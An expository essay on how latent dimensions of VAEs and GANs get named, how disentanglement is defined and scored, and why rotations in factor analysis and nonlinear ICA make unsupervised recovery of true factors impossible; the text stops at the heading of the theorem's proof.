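# Named latent dimensions and the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

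## Latent dimensions and how they get their names

A latent dimension is one of the numbers in the compressed code that a neural network learns for its data. Some networks compress an image of several thousand pixels into ten such numbers and then rebuild the image from them. Nobody specifies what the ten numbers should stand for. After training, a researcher varies one of them, watches what changes in the rebuilt image, and gives the number a name such as "size" or "rotation". People then tend to treat the number named "size" as a measurement of size. Whether they are right to do so matters most when one part of an AI system passes such numbers to another and somebody hopes to supervise the system by reading them.

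*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is the standard small example, a dataset of 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one white shape on a black background. A program drew the images from a list of settings. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, with one of 6 sizes, one of 40 orientations, and one of 32 positions along each axis. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives the total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 images. The dataset lists colour as a sixth setting, but the colour is always white.

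Each image is an observation, and each setting that differs across the images is a factor of variation. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an observation into a short list of numbers, called the code. A decoder turns a code back into an observation. The ideal code for dSprites has five numbers, one per factor, and is easy to describe because the makers of the images know the settings. A network trained on the images alone gets 4,096 pixel values per image and isn't told that factors such as size exist.

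### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

Much of the work on naming dimensions uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). They assume that data arise in two steps. First comes a draw of some hidden numbers *z* from a fixed distribution, the prior, and then an observation *x* produced from *z*. The decoder models the second step. The encoder works backwards, from *x* to the values of *z* that could have produced it, and its output is a range of values: for each dimension *j* it gives the mean μ<sub>j</sub> and the standard deviation σ<sub>j</sub> of a bell curve. Training takes a random sample from those bell curves, decodes it, and adjusts both networks to increase

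$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given codes sampled for *x*, assigns high probability to *x* itself. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they match. Here it compares the encoder's output with the prior, and the usual prior is a standard Gaussian in which every dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of the rest. With these choices the penalty is a plain sum over dimensions:

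$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

If the encoder gives a dimension μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, that dimension incurs no penalty and carries no information. If it places one image precisely, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, the penalty for that image is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Training therefore favours only the information that improves reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

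Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1, and left the rest of the VAE objective unchanged. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. They reasoned, roughly, that at least some of the factors behind the data are independent of one another, and that the prior is also independent across dimensions. Limiting how much information the code can carry should favour the most efficient code, which they expected to give each independent factor its own dimension. This was a hypothesis to be tested on images.

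Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, made the trade-off more exact. Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$I(x;z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code contains about the image. The second is the distance between the prior and *q(z)*, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A larger β penalises both more heavily. Penalising the second pushes the dimensions towards independence, which is what Higgins and colleagues wanted. But penalising the first removes information from the code, so reconstructions get blurrier, and a factor that alters only a few pixels can be lost altogether.

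Independent dimensions do not necessarily each follow one human-recognisable factor. A year later, several of the same researchers acknowledged in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) that nobody yet knew why the dimensions of a β-VAE lined up with such factors, and they proposed an explanation. Under a tight budget, the bell curves for different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that fits two images equally well. The resulting error is smallest when images with neighbouring codes look alike. Arranging the codes this way would still let the axes lie at any angle to the factors. But some factors affect reconstruction more than others. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place increases the error more than getting its size slightly wrong, so an efficient code represents position more precisely than size. Because the encoder sets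 a separate σ for each dimension, it can do this only if position and size occupy different dimensions.

To test part of this, Burgess and colleagues fed the true dSprites factors to a decoder through a channel whose capacity they raised from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, only position got through. The rebuilt images had the right size by 7.3 nats, the right shape by 15.4 and the right rotation by 23.8. This is decent evidence that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction, but it cannot show that an encoder would have found them, since the experimenters supplied the factors already separated. Burgess and colleagues also trained a β-VAE on unlabelled, coloured dSprites while slowly raising its capacity. Its dimensions appeared to follow position, size, shape, rotation and colour separately, though the evidence consisted of rows of pictures.

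### From a row of pictures to a word

Such a row is called a traversal. To make one, a researcher encodes an image, notes the mean value of each dimension, and then varies one dimension in small steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed. This range covers three standard deviations of the prior on either side. The researcher decodes each of these codes and lays the results side by side. After repeating this from a few other starting images, the researcher looks at what changes along the rows and writes down a word for it. Kim and Mnih considered this the only viable way to judge a code when the true factors are unknown, though they also found it slow and subjective.

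Higgins and colleagues named five of the ten latent dimensions learned on dSprites with β = 4. They named one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for scale and two for rotation, but none for shape. As an object makes a full turn, the values of the two rotation dimensions go through one cycle for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, following each shape's symmetry. The same pair of values can therefore mean one angle for a heart and another for a square. Higgins and colleagues described the code as good but not perfect. They wrote that agreement between the dimensions and the factors a human would pick was "not guaranteed" but, in their experience, "very common".

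Photographs come with no list of settings, so researchers name the dimensions only by looking at the images. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and reported dimensions for azimuth (which way the head faces), emotion, hair style, skin colour and image saturation. Another dimension, which runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, combines two concepts, and they labelled it "age/gender". On images of chairs they found azimuth, width and leg style. The ordinary VAE did worse on both datasets. On faces, for example, varying its azimuth dimension also changed the expression, the glasses and the apparent gender.

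Visual inspection also plays a part earlier, in the choice of β. The best value differs from dataset to dataset, and Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing it by inspecting traversals when the data has no labels. A researcher who follows that advice first selects the model whose traversal rows are easiest to name and then names them.

The habit is slightly older than β-VAE. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network tries to tell those images from real ones. They set aside a few of the random numbers as a code and rewarded the generator for images from which another network could recover that code. For handwritten digits, the code had one variable with ten categories and two continuous variables, which they named digit type, rotation and width. The name "digit type"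 is fairly easy to check, since matching each category to a digit gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. Without the added reward, varying the ten-category variable produced changes with no clear meaning.

For each factor of the rendered faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues displayed whichever of 5 random runs most resembled earlier results obtained with labels. They also tuned the training separately for azimuth, elevation and lighting, so the named face dimensions do not all come from one network. The chair model had a single continuous code, which corresponded to rotation under one setting and width under another. These examples show that training can produce a dimension that looks like rotation, but not how often it does.

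Researchers still name dimensions this way. *IB-GAN* (2025), which adds an information bottleneck to the same kind of generator, labels its CelebA traversals azimuth, skin tone, gender, smile, hair length and hair colour. In radio astronomy, Alphonse and Scaife (*Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, 2026) trained a β-VAE on images of radio galaxies and found variation they could describe as the number of components in a source and the asymmetry between its lobes. Since 1974, astronomers have distinguished galaxies that are brightest near the centre from those that are brightest at the edges. This distinction did not have its own dimension and appeared as a gradual transition across the code.

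Sometimes the goal is to name the dimensions. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in a dataset but have nothing to do with the task. They trained a β-VAE with 10 or 32 dimensions on each of six datasets and encoded every example. They then ranked the dimensions twice, once by how differently their values were distributed across the classes and once by how heavily a simple classifier relied on them. A human judge looked at traversals of the top few dimensions and decided what each one meant and whether it was a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

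In a set of lemon photographs, dimension 2 was the zoom level, and close-ups correlated with "bad quality". In chest X-rays, dimension 1 was the position of the patient, who tended to be closer to the scanner in the COVID-19 images. Across all six datasets, the judge needed to review only the top three dimensions to find the shortcut. Müller and colleagues argue that a person has to decide whether a correlation is valid or spurious, since a model trained on one dataset has little of the outside knowledge needed to tell.

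They also acknowledge that the appearance of the lungs can change along with the patient's position in that X-ray dimension. This hardly matters for their purpose, because the name "position" only had to prompt someone to check the data, and it did. The name would need to be much more accurate for someone who wanted to use dimension 1 to measure the patient's position in each scan. It also applies to only one trained model, because the same shortcut can appear in a different dimension on the next training run.

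### Named numbers between two modules

A person would read values off one by one to inspect an interface, the set of numbers through which one part of a system passes information to another. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a clear example, an agent that drives a simulated racing car. A VAE with over four million parameters compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. A separate controller, with 867 parameters, sets the steering, acceleration and brake as weighted sums of its inputs. In one test, those 32 numbers were the controller's only input. The car got round the track, but it wobbled and missed sharp corners. It scored 632 on average, against 906 when the controller also received the internal state of a network trained to predict the next frame's code. The online version of the paper has sliders for the 32 numbers, so a visitor can do a traversal by hand, dragging one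 slider and watching the decoded frame change.

A β-VAE can play the same role. In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) trained one on unlabelled observations, froze its encoder, and then trained an agent to act on the resulting code. Their example is an agent that should collect oranges and avoid apples. In training, the oranges are always in blue rooms and the apples in red ones; later the rooms are swapped. If the code records "room type = blue, object type = orange" as separate entries, the agent can ignore the room and keep collecting oranges. An agent whose code mixes object and room does well in training but fails after the swap.

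The same applies to a person monitoring the code. Suppose a dimension labelled "object type" tracks the combination of object and room. Its readings are correct on every training example but become unreliable when the rooms change, and the person presumably still needs them then.

Still, monitoring at such a point is attractive because thirty-two numbers are few enough to log, plot and set alarms on, which nobody can usefully do with four million parameters. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on an online forum, makes the general case for studying such interfaces. Two modules that cooperate need messages in a consistent format, so a person who works out the format once can read every later message, and editing a message should have fewer side effects than editing the network's weights. One commenter, after five years of reading a database's source code,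 doubted that large working systems have clean module boundaries. That is a fair objection to looking for interfaces inside a network that nobody designed around them, but it has less force against the racing agent, whose designers built the boundary in.

The designers of such a system still have to work out what each number means. They can name the dimensions by making traversals, as above, and then use those names to read the interface. Anyone who relies on the names needs to know whether training makes each dimension follow the factor it is named for and no other, and whether looking at the decoded images can establish that it does.

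## What it means for a code to be disentangled

A code is usually called "disentangled" if each dimension follows one factor and no other, but researchers have never agreed on one definition. Kim and Mnih said that changing one dimension should change one factor and leave the others more or less unchanged. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, said instead that changing one factor should change one dimension. The two definitions are equivalent if the code has as many dimensions as there are factors and loses no information about them. Otherwise, a code can satisfy one definition but not the other.

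An encoder for dSprites could store shape and size together in one whole number, using 1 to 6 for the six sizes of square, 7 to 12 for ellipses and 13 to 18 for hearts. Changing either factor would then alter just that one dimension, as Locatello and colleagues' version requires. But it would be misleading to name the dimension "size", because it also encodes shape.

### Requirements that can fail separately

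Most writers therefore split the idea into parts. Modularity means that each dimension depends on at most one factor. Compactness means that each factor sits in only one dimension. Informativeness means that somebody could recover the factors from the code at all. (The vocabulary is a mess: many papers use "disentanglement" for modularity alone and "completeness" for compactness.)

The number from 1 to 18 fails only modularity. A code with size in one dimension and the cube of size in another fails only compactness, and a code that records horizontal position and drops everything else fails only informativeness. If one dimension holds size plus position and another holds size minus position, adding and subtracting the two dimensions recovers both factors, but the code is neither modular nor compact.

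Modularity matters most to a person reading a named dimension, because without it the dimension's value can change even when the named factor does not. If the code also lacks compactness, deleting the dimension named "size" may not keep size from the next module, since another dimension may also store it.

None of these requirements fixes the order, sign or scale of the dimensions. A dimension equal to the negative of an object's size, or to the cube of its size, is as disentangled as one equal to the size. So even an accurate name identifies only which factor a dimension encodes, and doubling the dimension's value need not double the object's size.

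*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more formal definition based on symmetries, meaning transformations that change some properties of the world and leave others unchanged. In its example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A code is disentangled if it splits into parts such that each kind of transformation affects only its own part. A part may have several dimensions, so the definition does not require compactness. Whether a code is disentangled depends on how the transformations are divided, and some divisions are impossible. For example, no code can give each axis of three-dimensional rotation its own part, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order.

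### Uncorrelated, independent and disentangled

Disentanglement is easy to confuse with statistical properties that are simpler to train for. Two dimensions are uncorrelated if there is no linear trend between them. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that knowing one dimension gives no information about the other.

A code might store an object's random angle θ as cos θ and sin θ. Over a full turn, each number averages to zero and so does their product, so the two are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because when cos θ is 1, sin θ has to be 0.

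Independence isn't enough either. Let size *s* and position *p* be independent factors, each following a standard Gaussian, and let the code be

$$z_1 = \frac{s+p}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s-p}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The covariance of *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> is half the variance of *s* minus half the variance of *p*, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies that they are independent. Each is also a standard Gaussian, so the code matches the usual VAE prior as well as the pair (*s*, *p*) would. Yet enlarging the object changes both *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>. The next section proves the impossibility theorem, which extends this construction well beyond Gaussians.

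Kim and Mnih give an even simpler example, an encoder that returns the prior for every image, so that its dimensions are independent but carry no information about the image. They call independence necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, and it is necessary only because they assume that the factors themselves are independent. If large objects in a dataset tend to be near the bottom of the picture, accurate "size" and "vertical position" dimensions will be correlated, and a method that forces them to be independent will make at least one of them less accurate.

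### Scoring a code against known factors

Researchers have turned these requirements into scores between 0 and 1. Every standard score compares the code with the true factors, so it works on dSprites but not on unlabelled photographs.

The β-VAE paper introduced an early score for disentanglement. The experimenter picks a factor, generates pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in the other factors, encodes them, and averages the absolute differences in each dimension. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed, and its accuracy is the score. Kim and Mnih found that the score can be 100% even when the code doesn't represent one of the factors. Their example was a β-VAE with dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and scale but none for orientation. When all three dimensions varied, the classifier could infer that orientation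 was the fixed factor.

Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, also holds one factor fixed but uses the dimension that varies least relative to its normal variation. A majority vote links each dimension to a factor, and the score is how often these links correctly identify the fixed factor. This closes the loophole because no dimension stays still when the fixed factor is missing from the code.

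Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, dispensed with the classifier. Their mutual information gap, or MIG, asks how many bits each dimension *z*<sub>j</sub> carries about each factor *v*<sub>k</sub>. For each factor it takes the most informative dimension, subtracts the runner-up and divides by the entropy of the factor, which is the number of bits needed to specify it. The final score is the average over all *K* factors:

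$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

where *j*<sub>k</sub> is the most informative dimension for factor *k*.

Size in dSprites has six equally common values, so its entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 6, or 2.58 bits. Suppose one dimension carries 2.0 bits about size and the next best carries 0.4. The gap for size is (2.0 − 0.4) / 2.58 = 0.62. Without the subtraction, the result would be 0.78, even if a second dimension carried the same 2.0 bits. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value to detect both duplicated factors and codes whose axes lie at an angle to the factors. In the Gaussian example above, both dimensions are equally informative about size, so the gap is zero.

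MIG can give a perfect score to a dimension that completely mixes two factors, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to name dimensions. The number from 1 to 18 carries all 2.58 bits about size and all 1.58 bits about shape, so if no other dimension carries information about either, both gaps equal 1. Locatello and colleagues observe that MIG measures compactness rather than modularity. The same is true of the SAP score, which uses a similar gap but measures how well a simple classifier or regression predicts the factor from each dimension.

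DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, scores the requirements one by one. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the exact definitions. The experimenter trains a model, called a probe, to predict every factor from the code, and then records how heavily it relies on each dimension for each factor. For dimension *i*, these importances are rescaled to sum to 1 across the factors, giving shares *P*<sub>ik</sub>, and its disentanglement is

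$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}.$$

A dimension's score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares of importance across the factors, with logarithms to base *K*, the number of factors. The score is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.

With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so a dimension that looks 90% pure has a disentanglement score of only 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. If the dataset had five factors and the other three had no share, the same dimension would score 0.80, because the logarithm would have a larger base. The mixed shape-and-size number, judged on those two factors alone, has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 0, although it got the maximum score under MIG.

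The score for the whole code is an average of the *D*<sub>i</sub>, weighted by how much each dimension contributes to the predictions. Completeness applies the same entropy calculation to each factor across the dimensions, and informativeness comes from the probe's prediction error. If all three scores equal 1 and the code has as many dimensions as factors, Eastwood and colleagues prove that each dimension is an invertible function of exactly one factor. The proof assumes that a dimension has zero importance only if the probe does not use it. A code can be perfectly informative but have a disentanglement of 0, for example when every dimension mixes all the factors evenly and a linear probe can unmix them.

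Another score, confusingly named Modularity, uses mutual information to check whether each dimension depends on one factor. The penalty is the squared ratio of the dimension's information about the lesser factors to its information about the main one. If a dimension's information about two factors is in the ratio 9 to 1, the penalty is (1/9)<sup>2</sup> and Modularity is 0.99. DCI gave 0.53 for shares in the same ratio, so either score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

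### Changing the other factors deliberately

MIG and DCI summarise statistical relationships across a whole dataset, which can hide a dimension's occasional large errors. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the worst case instead. To compute their interventional robustness score for a "size" dimension, one fixes the size and notes the dimension's average reading, then varies position, shape and orientation in every available way and records the largest shift from that average. This largest shift is averaged over all sizes and divided by the largest shift from the overall mean when nothing is held fixed. The score is 1 minus the result. If the largest shift averages 0.5 units at a fixed size and is 2 units when nothing is fixed, the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

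Suter and colleagues applied this to 50 dimensions from five models trained on dSprites. One dimension followed scale almost linearly and ranked in the top 18% on an importance measure like that of DCI and in the top third on Modularity. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the position or orientation at a fixed scale could shift its value a lot. Each of these effects was noisy, and part of the low robustness came from several factors acting together, which is hard to detect with scores that compare one dimension with one factor at a time. Someone using that dimension to monitor scale would get accurate readings most of the time but inaccurate ones for certain positions.

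Suter and colleagues also don't require the factors to be independent, only that they don't cause one another. If a 3D printer produces certain shapes only in certain colours, comparing red objects with blue ones also compares shapes. Their score instead measures what would happen if only the colour changed. They estimate this from existing data by correcting for the other factors, which again requires labels for them.

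Robustness should be used alongside the other scores, as Suter and colleagues recommend. In their comparison of five models, the most robust, at 0.72, was the least informative and had the lowest importance score, at 0.16. They attribute the low importance score partly to how few of the model's dimensions were active.

### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and checked whether seven scores ranked them the same way. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores produce identical rankings and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On dSprites and its coloured and picture-background variants, the scores correlated strongly, apart from Modularity and, in part, the robustness score. On the other datasets the correlations were mild. The most strongly correlated pairs were the β-VAE score with the FactorVAE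 score, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

MIG and DCI disentanglement agree surprisingly well, given that they measure different requirements. This seems to be partly because the trained codes tended either to match factors and dimensions one to one or to mix many with many, and in those cases a code that scores well on compactness also scores well on modularity. The scores also differ in how they estimate the link between each dimension and each factor. When Locatello and colleagues computed all the scores from the same table of estimates, MIG agreed more with SAP and DCI completeness and less with DCI disentanglement.

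MIG and DCI disentanglement can rank individual models differently. Two models of coloured 3D shapes had traversals that looked about equally good, but one scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the other scored 0.33 and 0.94. DCI is the more relevant score for naming dimensions. Locatello and colleagues also recommend it, ideally computed from both probe importances and mutual information.

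Agreement between scores would not show that either is right, because no one knows exactly how well a trained network has separated the factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) therefore built codes by hand from the true factors, so they knew in advance how well each code separated them. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations, approached 1 for a thoroughly mixed code when the factors were strongly correlated. It also gave 1.0 to a code that had kept only one factor out of ten, and 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many dimensions as examples. For a linear mixture, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were still mixed. A high score is therefore decent evidence only if the score suits the data and the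 code, and reporting what random noise scores is an easy check.

### Who chooses the true factors

All of this assumes a list of true factors. For dSprites, the list comes from the people who wrote the program that generates the images. Other datasets often have more than one reasonable list, and a code that is disentangled with respect to one list can be entangled with respect to another.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give the example of a ball on a field. One can describe its position by *x* and *y*, or by its distance and angle from the centre. A ball 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the centre is 5 metres away at an angle of 53 degrees. Moving it one metre further east changes *x* and leaves *y* the same, but it changes both the distance, to 5.7 metres, and the angle, to 45 degrees. So a code that stores *x* and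 *y* is perfectly disentangled under the first description and entangled under the second, and the reverse holds for a code that stores distance and angle.

If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, *x* and *y* are independent but distance and angle from the centre are not, which is a reason to prefer *x* and *y*. On a circular field, the same reasoning favours distance and angle. Simon and colleagues don't want to rely on independence, because separate factors can be correlated. For example, temperature is correlated with altitude, but a heated room on a mountain shows that the two can vary separately. Simon and colleagues instead prefer descriptions in which every combination of values can occur, and they add a condition on how the factors affect the observation. Requiring every combination also selects *x* and *y* on the rectangle, where the ball can reach the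 far corners only at certain angles, and distance and angle on the circle. Under both criteria, the choice depends on the shape of the field, and a coach who cares only about the distance to the centre has no reason to accept it.

With colour, the disagreement is between two human conventions. A screen uses amounts of red, green and blue, while a painter might think of hue and brightness. Dimming an orange from (200, 100, 0) to (100, 50, 0) changes two of the screen's three numbers but only the brightness for the painter. Raising the green in the original orange to 250 changes one number for the screen but both hue and brightness for the painter. The symmetry-based definition from Higgins and colleagues accepts both conventions because it treats colour as one part of the code and allows any axes within it. This is reasonable for a definition, but it doesn't help someone label the individual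 dimensions inside the colour part.

Rotation is harder, because the image may not show the recorded angle. A square looks the same after a quarter turn. If a program draws squares at 40 evenly spaced angles, only 10 of the images differ, and no encoder can extract more than log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.32 of the 5.32 bits in the recorded angle. The best possible MIG for rotation is then 0.62, whatever the code. Even for a shape without symmetry, a single dimension has to jump somewhere, such as between 359 degrees and 0. Storing the cosine and sine removes the jump, and Suter and colleagues regard that as a more natural description of an angle. But the program records the angle as one factor, and the two numbers are equally informative about it, so MIG gives this code 0 for rotation.

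Physical quantities raise the same problem. Joshi and colleagues describe a simple circuit in which one can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with all four and a code with only temperature and current are both correct, at different levels of description. They conclude that the code alone cannot determine which level is appropriate. The choice depends on how the code will be used.

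In practice, whoever runs the evaluation chooses the list of factors. *GDLAM* (2026), which presents a model that learns codes for robot movements, reports Modularity, MIG and DCI against seven factors defined for the evaluation, six for the motion of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. An engineer who thinks in joint angles could list different factors and get different scores for the same code.

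## Why unlabelled data cannot determine the factors

Even if everyone agrees on the list of factors, unlabelled data can't in general determine those factors, because a second set, each a mixture of the originals, can produce exactly the same data. Psychologists encountered a simple version of this problem about a century ago, when they tried to infer mental abilities from test scores.

### Rotating the factors

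Factor analysis explains many test scores by a few hidden factors:

$$x = \Lambda \xi + \varepsilon.$$

Here *x* is one person's list of scores and *ξ* is that person's list of factors. Λ is the matrix of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each test, and *ε* is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. In the standard version, the factors are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

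Suppose three verbal and three mathematical tests have scores scaled to variance 1. Each verbal test has a loading of 0.8 on the first factor and 0.2 on the second, and the reverse holds for each mathematical test. The correlation between two verbal tests is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the correlation between a verbal and a mathematical test is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A psychologist would probably name the factors "verbal ability" and "mathematical ability".

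Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors. All six tests have a loading of 0.71 on the first. On the second, the verbal tests have a loading of 0.42 and the mathematical tests −0.42. The correlation between two tests of the same kind is still 0.71² + 0.42² = 0.68, and between a verbal and a mathematical test it is still 0.71² − 0.42² = 0.32. But the natural names for the factors are now "general ability" and something like "verbal rather than mathematical leaning". Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models predict the same distribution of scores, and testing more people would not help us choose between them.

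The same holds for any rotation of any number of Gaussian factors, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. They also roughly compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns. With ten tests and ten factors, there are 100 loadings to find from only 55 distinct variances and covariances. They define a model as identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of data, and by that definition this model is not identifiable.

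Psychologists therefore picked a rotation and then named the axes. One common choice, simple structure, makes each test depend mainly on a few factors. Here it would favour "verbal" and "mathematical". That makes the factors easier to name, but it isn't evidence that the mind contains those two abilities instead of the other two.

### What stays open after the rotation is fixed

Even after the psychologist chooses a rotation, the test scores don't determine each person's factor values. With six tests and two factors, the model assigns each person eight hidden numbers (two factors and six unexplained parts), but the psychologist has only six scores. Edwin Wilson, reviewing Charles Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*, pointed out that several different variables could serve as *g*, Spearman's factor of general intelligence. Louis Guttman later worked out how different these variables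 could be.

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, restates the construction. The scores give a best estimate of a factor, but this estimate varies less from person to person than the model says the factor should. Adding random noise unrelated to the scores makes up the missing variance, and the sum then has every property that the model requires of the factor. Infinitely many choices of noise will do. If ρ is the correlation between the best estimate and the factor, two valid versions of the factor can have a correlation as low as

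$$2\rho^2 - 1.$$

Suppose *g* accounts for a quarter of the variance of each test. With three tests, ρ² is 0.5 and the formula gives a lowest possible correlation of 0, so two versions of *g* can both fit the model perfectly and be uncorrelated. With 30 tests the lowest possible correlation is 0.82, and with 300 it is 0.98.

The statistician David Bartholomew thought this was ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved number, which a probability distribution can express. Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty, but replies that the best estimate still doesn't behave as the factor does in the model.

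Whoever is right, the problem shrinks as the number of measurements grows, and Peeters proves that it vanishes in the limit if each factor keeps affecting a fixed share of the measurements. Images have thousands of pixel values, so this kind of indeterminacy is probably minor for them, although the proof covers only the linear model. More measurements don't help with rotation, because even in the limit the rotated factors are as valid as the originals.

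Peeters also warns that describing a factor in words neither explains it nor establishes that it exists. All four names in the example above were easy to think of, but the scores give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Peeters adds that a factor nobody can put into words can still deserve to count as real, as long as the model that includes it describes the data well.

### Linear mixtures that can be unmixed

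Factor analysis cannot determine the rotation of the factors because independent standard Gaussians have the same joint distribution after any rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the factors are independent but not Gaussian. In the usual example, several people talk at once at a party, and several microphones each record a different weighted sum of their voices. Linear ICA can recover the separate voices from the recordings alone.

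Suppose two independent factors are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent. When the first is at its maximum of 1.41, the point is at a corner of the diamond, so the second must be 0. A method that searches for independent coordinates would therefore reject the rotated pair.

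For factors with smooth densities, a short calculation gives the same answer. It is the two-factor case of a proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues. If the rotated coordinates are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one function of each coordinate, so its mixed second derivative is zero. For a rotation by an angle θ, that derivative is

$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\big[(\log p_1)''(s_1) - (\log p_2)''(s_2)\big],$$

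where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the densities of the original factors *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. It can be zero everywhere in only two ways. Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, so that the rotation merely swaps the factors or flips their signs, or both second derivatives equal the same constant, which happens only when both factors are Gaussian. One Gaussian factor among several therefore does no harm, but nothing can separate two of them from each other.

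Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can look for the combinations of recordings that are least Gaussian.

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, explains that the order, sign, scale and offset of each factor remain undetermined after this, although none of these matters for disentanglement. Forré traces the mathematics to theorems that Darmois and Skitovich published in the 1950s. ICA researchers later rediscovered and popularised these theorems, notably through a 1994 paper by Comon.

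### Nonlinear mixtures that cannot

Images are not weighted sums of their factors. Moving a white square to the right turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black, and which pixels change depends on where the square was. So a decoder for images has to be nonlinear. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, knowing that the factors are non-Gaussian no longer helps identify them.

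Georges Darmois had found the reason by 1952. Take any two measured quantities, such as people's height and weight. Replace each person's weight by their weight percentile among people of the same height:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(\text{weight} \le x_2 \mid \text{height} = x_1).$$

A person's weight percentile among people of the same height is evenly spread between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine the person's weight, so replacing weight with the percentile loses no information.

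But one could also start from weight and compute each person's height percentile among people of the same weight, which gives another independent pair. The same method works for an arbitrary combination, such as height plus twice weight. Each choice gives a different pair of "independent components" for the same people, and independence provides no reason to prefer any of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component. In a set of photographs, the brightness of the top left pixel would qualify as a factor of variation.

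In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the construction to any number of variables by taking the variables one at a time and making each independent of those before it. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) restate their theorem in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*: a random vector with any distribution can be transformed into independent standard Gaussians, with its first component changed only by stretching.

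Knowing the true factors' distributions doesn't help either. Suppose a researcher knows that both factors are uniform. Darmois's percentile is already uniform, and replacing the height with its percentile makes it uniform too. So the wrong components can have exactly the same distributions as the true factors.

All of this assumes that each observation is a separate draw from one distribution, with no time order and no label. An ordinary folder of unlabelled images meets these conditions.

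### The theorem and its proof

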